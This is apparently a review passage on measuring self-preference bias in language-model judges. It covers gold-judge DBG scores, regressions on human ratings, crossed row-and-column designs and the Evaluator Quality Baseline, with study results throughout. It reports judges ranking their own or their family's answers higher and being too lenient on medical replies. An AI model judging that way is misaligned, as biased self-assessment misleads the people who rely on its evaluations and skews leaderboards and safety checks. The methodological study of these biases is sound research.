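The researchers give two reasons to expect similar behaviour on open-ended tasks. First, whatever causes self-preference, such as a preference for familiar phrasing, is part of the model, so it should operate on any task. Second, open-ended tasks often contain parts that someone can check, such as the facts in a persuasive essay. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some self-preference on such tasks, but they don't indicate how much.

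### Gold judges

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference bias on open-ended tasks by replacing the answer key with gold judges, models outside the comparison whose verdicts stand in for ground truth. Its DBG score (difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give the same answers.

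Let δ be the gap in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, expressed as the log-odds that an unbiased judge would prefer the judge's answer. The judge adds a bonus b for its own work. If σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the score is the average over all questions of

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ).

The gold judges supply an estimate of σ(δ), which separates the bonus from quality.

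The same bonus produces a smaller score when one model's answers are much better than the other's. With b = 0.4 and two equally good answers, the judge chooses its own answer 60% of the time instead of 50%, which gives a score of 10 points. If its answer is far better (δ = 3), the probability rises only from 95.3% to 96.8%, which gives a score of 1.5 points. Two judges' DBG scores are therefore comparable only if the quality gaps in their comparisons are similar.

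The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which decided by majority vote. The judges under test came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 lines. The researchers kept the two groups apart to avoid preference leakage, which is a judge's bias towards models trained on data that the judge or a related model produced. They also capped answer length to limit length bias.

On 500 AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen2.5-72B judged that its own answers beat Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same answers, put Qwen's win rate at 50.0%, and the gold judges put it at 54.5%. By the gold judges' standard, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama favoured itself by 4.5. An analyst with only the two models' verdicts might have suspected Qwen of a slight bias towards itself.

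DBG scores fell steeply as models grew. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model (0.5B) scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14B model scored 2.1. Under the decomposition, this is compatible with the finding that larger models are more inclined to back their own wrong answers. A large model's answers are seldom the worse ones, so a high W adds little to its net bias, whereas a tiny model's answers are nearly always worse, so even a moderate W adds a great deal.

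A tiny model can get a high DBG score without preferring its own answers. Suppose its answers deserve to win 10% of the time and it picks each winner at random with equal odds. Its unearned credit is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 points, and its unrecognized merit is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 points, so its net bias is 40 points. This may be roughly what happened with the smallest Qwen model, which gave its own losing answers 49.8% of its vote in the repeat by Roytburg and colleagues.

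The DBG scores of large models are close to the limit of what the measurement can detect. If a judge and the gold panel disagree on a fifth of 500 instructions, the standard error of the score is about 2 points, so a score of 2.1 is compatible with no bias.

Chen, Wang and colleagues checked their gold judges against people on 100 instructions, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The gold judges gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and the human annotators gave it 63%. But the two groups agreed on only 74 of the 100 instructions, and judges with those win rates would agree on about 54 by chance. The win rates match better than the individual verdicts because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Even the three-point difference in win rates is as large as some of the DBG scores the panel is meant to establish. The test pair was also easy to judge, since one model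 was almost nine times the size of the other. The researchers acknowledged that stronger gold judges, such as GPT-4o, might have been more reliable, but ruled them out because of the cost.

### Human scores in a regression

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores as the standard. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators scored every answer on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and faithfulness to the source text. In November 2024, the same nine models scored the answers on the same scales.

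The regression allows for judges that are more generous than people or that spread their scores more narrowly. Slightly simplified, it predicts the score that a judge gives an answer as

c + β·S + γ·own + λ·family + η.

S is the average human score for the answer, c is how generously the judge scores overall, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-preference bias. The variable "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ is family preference. The last term, η, adjusts for which of the six qualities is being scored.

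In the researchers' illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. Without the human scores, the regression could not separate γ from the quality of the judge's own answers.

The results differed by model:

| Judge | Self-preference bias | Family preference |
|---|---|---|
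| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | positive | positive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | positive | positive |
| Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet | almost none | positive |
| Llama 3 8B | negative | none found |

Llama 3 8B's negative self-bias came largely from its faithfulness scores, where people saw hardly any difference between the models. The positive biases were small, but so were the gaps between models, since most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about 0.02 apart, roughly the size of the bias, so the bias could determine which ranked higher.

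Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tested whether length could explain the results. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores, and adding a term for length left the estimates of self-preference bias almost unchanged. The length term required only token counts, whereas estimating γ required three people's ratings of six qualities for each of 5,364 answers, or about 96,500 ratings. A new generation of models would need new ratings.

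All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. But most answers scored near the top of the scale, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, and about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness.

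Noise of this kind can make the estimate of self-preference bias systematically too high or too low, as well as less precise. Suppose that a judge's answers are better than average, but the human scores are so noisy that the regression attributes only half of the difference to quality. If the judge recognizes the full difference, the regression will attribute the rest to γ, as if the judge were favoring its own answers. For a model whose answers are worse than average, the same error makes γ too low. The results partly fit this pattern. Two of the stronger models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had positive estimates and one of the weakest (Llama 3 8B) had a negative one, but the pattern does not explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's positive estimate. The researchers acknowledge that variation among annotators could inflate their estimates.

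They also assume that people and judges share any other preferences that affect the scores. If a judge prefers long answers more strongly than people do but writes short ones, it may score its own answers lower for being short, which can hide a real bias in their favour. An analyst can control for length, but not for a preference that nobody has measured.

### Models as the standard for other models

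Human scores are expensive and noisy, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that simply replacing them with judges' scores would be circular, because a judge's scores for its own answers would help define how good those answers are. As a check, they removed one model family's answers and verdicts at a time and used that family's average scores as the standard for the remaining models. Claude's scores could then help assess GPT-4o and Llama, but never Claude. The estimates stayed broadly the same. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers, and Llama 3 8B still marked its own down.

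This check stops a model from validating its own judgments, but it can't rule out errors that the model families share. If the gold judges also give the answers under test a bonus, the DBG score measures the judge's bonus relative to theirs. A judge will look less biased than it is if the whole panel favors its style, and more biased if the panel dislikes it. A majority vote helps when the gold judges err independently, but not when they all learned to prefer the same kind of answer. Roytburg and colleagues accordingly warn that labels from neutral models, though free of self-preference, are not definitive gold standards.

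In one experiment, the gold judge was not clearly neutral. The experiment repeated a study of news summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. GPT-5's instructions had been tuned on a small set of human judgments. All three models come from OpenAI. If GPT-5 favors models from its own family, it will sometimes judge an inferior GPT-4 summary to be better, and the experiment will count GPT-4's choice of its own summary as legitimate.

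The strongest models are the hardest to assess with a panel of other models. If better problem-solvers also tend to be better judges, a panel of weaker models will sometimes miss merits that the strongest model detects in its own answers. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers about one position higher than the other seven judges did, all of which had written lower-ranked answers. Some of that gap may be bias, and some may be better judgment. A review by doctors who did not know which model wrote each answer could help to separate the two, but it was incomplete when *The Judge Is Not Impartial* appeared.

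## Comparing different judges on the same answer

One judge's verdicts cannot separate a bonus for its own answers from the quality of those answers, and a small regression shows why.

Suppose the judge's average score for an answer by model m is

c + q(m) + φ·L + a·own(m),

where c is the judge's general generosity, q(m) is how good m's answers are compared with the average, L is the length of the answer, and own(m) is 1 if m is the judge itself and 0 otherwise. L changes from one answer to the next, so comparing m's longer answers with its shorter ones gives φ. But own(m) has the same value for everything m writes. If the judge's own answers score 0.5 above average at equal length, then q = 0.5 with a = 0 fits the data exactly as well as q = 0.1 with a = 0.4. More questions only make the total of 0.5 more precise. Adding rival models doesn't help either, since each brings an unknown q of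 its own.

A second judge supplies the missing variation, because only one of the two judges wrote the answer. Dubois and colleagues collected a small amount of such data in 2024, when three models judged the same answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%, although Mistral still ranked itself below both of those models. Part of the gap is not specific to Mistral's own answers, since it also gave the three other models in the comparison win rates that were 6.9 points higher on average than GPT-4 Turbo did. For its own answers the difference was 12.8 points, which leaves about 6 points that apply only to them.

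If two models judge only each other, we can measure only the sum of their biases. Separating the two biases requires a third judge that is neutral between the models, or an independent measure of quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore needed gold judges to tell Qwen2.5-72B's bias from Llama-3.1-70B's.

### Reading across a row and down a column

In a crossed design, every judge assesses the answers of every model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this design to measure family preference in four open model families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge assessed answers from its own family and the other families, but never its own answers. For each of 194 open-ended prompts, there were six pairings of families, and each of the four judges read each pair in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

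A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. P(j,c) is the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c, and the 16 averages form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. The researchers break each cell into four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j,c).

Here μ is a constant, a(j) is how much support judge j gives overall, and b(c) is how strong the judges as a group consider candidate c. The interaction γ(j,c) is the extra support judge j gives candidate c beyond the other terms. Every comparison divides one point between two candidates, so each judge's row averages 0.5. That makes μ equal to 0.5 and a(j) equal to zero for every judge. By convention, the b values sum to zero, and the γ values sum to zero along every row and column.

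The obvious way to look for favouritism is to read across a judge's row and compare its support for its own family, f, with its support for the other three. The cell for its own family is 0.5 + b(f) + γ(f,f). In the other three cells, the b values sum to −b(f) and the γ values to −γ(f,f), so those cells average 0.5 − [b(f) + γ(f,f)]/3. The difference is

(4/3)·[b(f) + γ(f,f)].

The result still includes the family's strength, b(f), so a judge from a strong family will look biased even if it doesn't raise the scores of models in that family.

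Reading down the column instead compares the support that family f receives from its own judge with what it receives from the other three. Each of those three cells contains the same b(f), and their γ values again sum to −γ(f,f), so they average 0.5 + b(f) − γ(f,f)/3. The difference is

(4/3)·γ(f,f),

and the family's strength has cancelled out. The table below gives both comparisons for the four families, with the row figures for Llama and Gemma worked out from the published cells.

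| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Column difference | Row difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |

A judge's row difference, the score it gives its own family minus the average it gives the others, depends on the family's strength as well as the judge's bias. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a row difference of 0.160. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. These differences make Qwen's judge look the most biased of the four and Yi's look perfectly fair, but the other judges also rated Qwen highly and Yi poorly. Strength added 0.084 to Qwen's row difference and took 0.080 from Yi's, and without it both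 are 0.076. Across the four families, the row differences had a correlation of 0.95 with a standard estimate of each family's ability, so they measured ability almost exclusively.

Averaged over the four families, a candidate received 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). This average is the same by row and by column because the b values sum to zero, so the error affects only how the preference is divided among the families.

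The 6.7 points somewhat overstate how far these judges depart from a neutral one, because the comparison judges favour their own families too. Each contest has only one point to share, so this favouritism lowers the other families' scores. If all four families are equally partial, a neutral judge's score would fall between those of a family's own judge and the comparison judges, and the lift over the neutral judge would be three-quarters of 6.7, or about 5 points. Both 5 and 6.7 points are large compared with the median gap between neighbours in the AlpacaEval top ten of May 2026, which was 1.09 points.

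The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 variants of the analysis, and the estimate was positive in all of them but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge cut the estimate to 3.7 points. Position bias was also severe, with the judge picking a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed, and in 78.8% for Gemma's judge. The researchers scored those cases as ties, which hides any preference the judge may have had. The small number of model families also limits the evidence. When the researchers shuffled the family labels instead of resampling the prompts, the p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.038. Four judges can be matched with four candidates in only 24 ways, so this kind of test can hardly give a smaller value.

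As a check on quality, two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. All four judges' verdicts were available for 248 of these. In a regression on those pairs, the log-odds of a judge supporting an answer were 0.370 higher when the model that wrote it belonged to the judge's family. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed this figure to 0.382, which the researchers read as independent evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect.

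Controlling for human verdicts is a weaker check than it sounds. All four judges assessed every pair, so whether a judge and a candidate are from the same family is unrelated, by design, to how good the answer is. Controlling for any property of the answers, including human verdicts, would therefore leave the self-preference estimate roughly unchanged. The verdicts would be more useful in cases where a family's own judge disagrees with the other three, because there they could show which side was right.

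### One medical answer, eight rankings

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the column comparison to models from 2026 and includes each judge's own answers. Its main measure, Answer Rank Bias, uses the rankings that eight models made of one another's answers to 620 medical questions. If r(k,j) is the rank that judge k gives model j's answer to a question, with 1 the best, and J is the number of judges, then

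Answer Rank Bias = [sum of r(k,j) over all judges k other than j] / (J − 1) − r(j,j).

A value of +2 means the judge ranked its own answer two places higher than the other judges did on average. The average ranks in the table are derived from the study's win rates.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
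| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The size of the bias didn't track answer quality. The panel rated GPT-5.6 Sol's answers as middling, yet it had the largest bias as a judge, while Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and had the fourth-largest bias. Claude's bias can't rise much, however, because it already ranks its own answers first nearly every time.

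Rankings have an advantage over scores here because every judge has the same eight ranks to assign, so a judge's general severity doesn't affect the comparison, as was also true in the one-point contests between families. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two positions higher than the other judges did. Each judge also scored the answers from 0 to 5, and Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the others gave them. The scores alone would suggest a bias against its own answers, but both results are possible if Terra scores severely in general.

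The result held when the researchers removed the scoring criteria from the instructions (+1.26 on a sample of 100 questions). The effect was smaller in another task, where the models conducted 200 simulated consultations and then ranked the transcripts. The average there was between +0.53 and +0.62, depending on how much of the conversation the judge could see.

For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with the author's name shown on each answer. Self-preference fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 positions, a change of −0.094 (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040). Hiding names therefore does not prevent most of this effect, whatever its cause.

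Chae and colleagues found that labels had a much clearer effect in their experiment with story ideas. They told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming the models, and the label was false half the time. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had really made them. The two results may be compatible. The label "your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, whereas the name GPT-5.6 Sol does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. The style and content of the medical answers also gave plenty of other information about their authors, while the lists of story ideas gave very little.

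*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with smaller models. Nine judges marked short answers from five models as correct or incorrect. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other families did. The effect was also positive in five of six comparisons where the judge and the answering model were different models from the same family. Each question had a reference answer, and the judges' guidelines defined what counted as correct, so clear criteria do not by themselves remove the preference.

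### What all the judges like

Column comparisons cancel everything the judges have in common. Suppose every judge gives candidate c an extra t(c) because of its polished style. The cell becomes 0.5 + b(c) + t(c) + γ(j,c). The unwarranted t(c) is indistinguishable from real strength and cancels along with b(c) in the column difference. If the judges only partly share a preference, the comparison shows only the excess. A judge that adds 0.3 for its own style, on a panel that adds 0.2 for the same style, appears to have a bias of 0.1.

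Detecting a preference that LLM judges share requires a judge who doesn't share it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models from 2023 and 2024 write descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same models then chose between two items, one described by a model and the other by a person, though both descriptions were of the same item. The models picked the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while human research assistants picked it 36% of the time. The gap was narrower for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). The human figures are rough because there were only 13 assistants, but the difference on products is too large for that alone to explain.

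These experiments also form a crossed design, since the same five models were both writers and judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, fitted the same kind of row-and-column model as Awuni and colleagues. A model chose its own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than the row and column effects predicted (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of five points, so a large premium is unlikely, but one of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. All five judges, from four developers, chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. If the experiment had involved only models, this would have looked like well-founded agreement that GPT-4 writes good product descriptions.

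Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this interest, but anyone can repeat the calculation from public data. A regression on the 21,828 individual choices found a highly significant own-model premium, even after accounting for links between choices about the same item. But whole cells of the table vary for reasons unrelated to authorship, and the premium was no longer significant (p = 0.14) when the analysis treated each cell, rather than each choice, as the unit. With five writers and five judges, there are only 25 cells per dataset, however many questions each one contains. Żatuchin calculates that adding models to such a study improves it more than adding questions.

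Studies with crossed designs have found both a large self-preference and no detectable self-preference. The models in the medical study were two years newer, and they ranked long answers against one another instead of choosing between a model's text and a person's. Either difference could have affected the result, and nobody has yet tested them separately.

More recent judges also share biases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 medical conversations and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply. The same four models then judged whether each reply dealt properly with the missing information, for instance by asking for it. After an adjustment for each judge's leniency, the judges favoured their own replies. Of the 24 ways to match the four judges with the four models, matching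 each judge with itself gave the strongest association (p = 0.04). GPT-5.5 gained about 10 percentage points from its own judging, enough to change which model looked safest.

Afrasyab had two independent clinicians label 50 of the replies. The four judges accepted between 66% and 84% of them, while the stricter clinician accepted 52%. All four were significantly more lenient than that clinician, on a point where leniency could put a patient at risk. Comparing the judges only with one another would not have revealed this. Philipp and colleagues found that seven of the nine models also shared a tendency to mark nearly every answer, declining at most 0.51% of the time, whereas physicians declined more often as the questions got harder.

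Judges from different developers make many of the same mistakes as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how this happens when a judge marks answers to questions it would itself get wrong: if the other model made the same error, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

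n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges with ρ = 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were worth about 2.2. The average verdict of the outside judges, which every column comparison relies on, is therefore much less independent evidence than their number suggests, and the same goes for panels proposed as a remedy.

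### Writing and judging by the same standards

A positive interaction shows that a judge rates its own answers higher than other judges do, but not that it does so because the answers are its own. A model that has learned to favour thoroughness will write thorough answers and give thorough answers higher scores. It will then prefer its own answers without recognizing them.

Suppose model A's answer deserves 8 for completeness and 4 for concision, and model B's deserves 5 and 7. As a judge, A bases 70% of the score on completeness and 30% on concision. B uses the opposite weights.

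| | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from judge A | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Score from judge B | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Each judge scores its own answer 1.2 points higher than the other's. In a column comparison, A's answer gets 1.6 points more from A than from B, and B's gets 0.8 points more from B than from A. Yet authorship doesn't affect either judge's scores. A would have given the same text 6.8 even if a third model had written it.

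Several of the results fit this account. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study favoured answers they had not written, which may be partly because they were familiar with text from related models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that models that share an architecture or training data may share an "evaluation lens". In the medical study, names made hardly any difference, as one would expect if the judges were responding to the answers' content.

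The experiment with story ideas is the most direct test so far, and it counts against the idea that shared standards automatically produce self-preference. The models' selections should have reflected their standards, and they were distinctive. A simple classifier could tell which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If models judged by the standards they had used to choose, they should have favoured their own selections, but Chae and colleagues' adjusted estimate of self-preference was almost exactly zero. This evidence isn't decisive. A model's choices may reflect habit as much as judgment, and every judge had to score the same four qualities, which may have overridden the standards it would have applied by itself.

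If a preference does come from shared standards, whether it counts as bias depends on what the judge was supposed to measure. On a mathematics problem, a judge that chooses its own wrong solution because the solution is thorough has made a mistake, even if it really does favor thoroughness. A judge that keeps rewarding detail when the instructions ask for the shortest adequate answer is also mistaken. But if the task is to choose the more helpful of two sound answers, and the instructions don't specify helpful to whom, judges A and B may simply disagree, as people who read both answers could.

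Even reasonable disagreement between judges does harm on a leaderboard, because a model that also serves as the judge is ranked by its own standards, which gives it an advantage. Its rivals can lose several places even if no one can identify an error in the scoring. Someone choosing a model for a particular group of users needs a ranking based on those users' standards and has no reason to adopt the judge's.

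One way to tell the two apart is to look at cases where the judge's standards favor the other model's answer. If A chooses answers for their completeness, it should choose B's answer whenever B's is more complete. If A still chooses its own answer in those cases, something other than its stated standard is affecting its choice. This test works for the same reason that length correction does. Completeness varies among a single model's answers, so its effect can be estimated separately from the effect of authorship. But the test requires someone to name the standard and measure how well each answer meets it.

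In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, other things being equal. Answer Rank Bias cancels out any preference for length that all eight judges share. If one judge favored length more than the others, its self-preference should have been greater on its longer answers. On the medical questions it was smaller, by 0.54 places for each doubling in length, perhaps because long answers already ranked near the top and had less room to rise. In the simulated consultations it was greater, by 0.24 to 0.33 places. So length may account for some of the self-preference in the consultations, but it doesn't explain the results in both tasks. Reasoning conventions, choice of evidence and willingness to hedge could have a similar effect, but they are harder to measure than length.

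Human experts can settle only some of these disagreements. Afrasyab's stricter clinician accepted 52% of the replies, and the other accepted 70%. A judge that accepted 60% would be too lenient by the first clinician's standard and too severe by the second's.

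## Separating self-preference from ordinary judging error

A judge that cannot solve a problem will often judge answers to it badly. Suppose a judge calculates a probability as 1/3 because it overlooks one of the cases, and then has to choose between its own answer and the correct answer, 1/2. If it overlooks the same case again, it will choose 1/3. It would do the same if another model had written that answer, so its mistake is not evidence of favouritism.

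This problem affects every measure of harmful self-preference, because a judge can wrongly prefer its own answer only on questions where its rival's answer was better. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference persisted particularly on questions the judge had answered poorly, where ordinary judging error would also appear.

A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is right will split its vote about evenly, while one that is confidently wrong will give nearly all of its vote to any answer that shares its mistake. Both will often vote for their own wrong answers, and only comparing these votes with their votes for other models' wrong answers can show whether authorship affects the judge's vote.

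### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues built that comparison and called it the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, and record how much of its vote the judge gives its own wrong answer. Then they find another model that also got the question wrong, which they call a proxy. The judge compares the proxy's wrong answer with the same correct answer from the rival. For each question x, the result is

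Δ(x) = s(judge's own wrong answer) − s(proxy's wrong answer),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer, averaged over both orders. If several proxies failed the question, the second term is the average over all of them. A judge that gives its own wrong answers 60% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 52% has an excess of 8 points. A paired t-test then checks whether the average excess is reliably above zero. On open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, the method uses answers that the gold judges ranked below the rival's.

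The researchers applied the baseline to recreated versions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 queries, nine datasets and 16 models, most from 2024. Of the 54 results in their table, each for one judge on one task, 28 (52%) remained significant. If no judge favoured its own answers, about three would have been significant by chance, so at least some of the self-preference is real.

The paper's best-known figure is that the baseline reduces measured bias by 89.6%. This is the average relative reduction across 50 results, excluding four on news summaries; including those raises it to 93.5%. In absolute terms, judges in the 50 results gave their own wrong answers an average of 38.8% of their vote, 4.8 points more than they gave other models' wrong answers.

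In the table, 26 of 54 results (48%) were not significant, so the 89.6% figure does not mean that 89.6% of judges are unbiased. The plain-language summary that Roytburg and colleagues wrote for ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026, comes close to that reading when it describes real self-preference as absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The percentage also depends on how much bias was measured before the baseline was applied. For example, a judge that tosses a coin votes for its own wrong answers half the time, so the baseline reduces its measured "bias" by 100%, even though few people would have said it favored itself before the correction.

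### The larger judges keep an excess

The table below gives some of the results. The excess is in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own wrong answers | Excess over others' wrong answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 | 873 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 | 173 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
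| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | XSum summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 | 173 |

On AlpacaEval, the baseline nearly reverses the ranking of the Qwen judges by bias. The smallest model voted for its own worse answers most often and the 32B model least often, so the smallest looks the most biased by raw rates. But it also gave half of its vote to other models' worse answers, apparently because it couldn't tell the answers apart. The 32B model rejected most of the worse answers, but it voted for its own noticeably more often than for other models'.

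The excess also grew steadily with model size on MMLU, from 2.8 points for the 3B Qwen model to 19.3 for the 72B model, with the three sizes in between at 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1. It showed no such trend on the Python exercises, where it was only 0.5 points for the 32B model and 10.3 for the 72B model.

Some of these figures are based on very little data. With only 20 examples, Qwen2.5-72B's excess on MATH500 ranged from 4.9 to 38.8 points depending on the rival. On the same task, seven of the eleven judges had a negative excess (five, according to the paper's text). The AlpacaEval samples are larger, but the benchmark has only 805 instructions, so 1,476 examples against a single rival must repeat some of them. The t-test treats the examples as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

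Breaking the results down by rival helps explain the high rates in the original MATH500 study, where Qwen2.5-72B always chose its own wrong answer against five of its seven opponents. In the replication, it gave its own wrong answers 99.6% of its vote against Mistral-7B's correct ones, but it also gave other models' wrong answers about 95%. Almost any wrong solution beat Mistral's correct one, perhaps because a weak model can reach the right result and still explain it badly.

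### How well the wrong answers match

The baseline matches answers only on whether they lost to the rival. A competent judge will find a wrong solution with a single slip more convincing than one that makes no sense, regardless of which model wrote them.

The results for news summaries show how much this can matter. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4 gave 49% of its vote to its own losing summaries and 67% to the proxies' losing summaries. This looks like a strong bias against itself, but the proxies' losing summaries may have been better, since the proxies (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B) were all more than a year newer than the original GPT-4. The gold judge was also an OpenAI model. If it favoured GPT-4's style, GPT-4's summaries would have lost only when they were clearly worse, which would make the excess even more negative. These four results are therefore poor evidence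 about how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge their own summaries.

Roytburg and colleagues defend the matching by comparing overall win rates. Judges that beat their rivals more often tended to have proxies that did so too, with a correlation of 0.85. This supports the matching on average, but it doesn't guarantee a good match on any one task. They also repeated the analysis without proxies from the judge's own family, in case a family preference was raising the baseline, and the results hardly changed.

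A second difficulty comes from judges with firm but mistaken views. The judge that believes the answer is 1/3 has a reason to choose its own answer over the correct one, but no reason to choose a proxy's answer of 1/4. The baseline would count the difference between the two votes as self-preference, even though it reflects the judge's belief about probability.

In an appendix, Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only proxies whose final answer matched the judge's. They also tried keeping only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the average excess in percentage points across the three tasks with an answer key, with standard errors in brackets.

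| Judge | All proxies | Same final answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |

All three judges still preferred their own version of the same mistake, so a shared wrong conclusion does not explain the excess. This is the paper's best evidence that the excess has a cause beyond judging error. The size of the effect is much less certain. With the two closest proxies, only the 72B model's excess is about twice its standard error, and the excess changed sign between the three versions for four of the eleven judges tested.

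The paper's other argument for judging error is weaker. It measures how undecided a judge is by the entropy of its vote,

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the judge is certain and 1 when it is split evenly. Across experiments, the entropy when judges read their own wrong answers was closely correlated with the entropy when they read a proxy's (0.85). The researchers infer that favouritism is unlikely to be behind the uncertainty. But H(0.3) and H(0.7) are equal. A judge could give a proxy's wrong answer 30% of its vote and its own 70% without any change in entropy.

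Even a perfect match would not rule out that the judge writes and judges by the same standards. The swap replaces the whole text, so the preference that remains after removing ordinary judging error could come from any feature of the judge's own writing.

### Pairs of equal quality

The Evaluator Quality Baseline covers only answers that lost. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead looked at answers of about equal quality, where a judge has no obvious reason to prefer its own.

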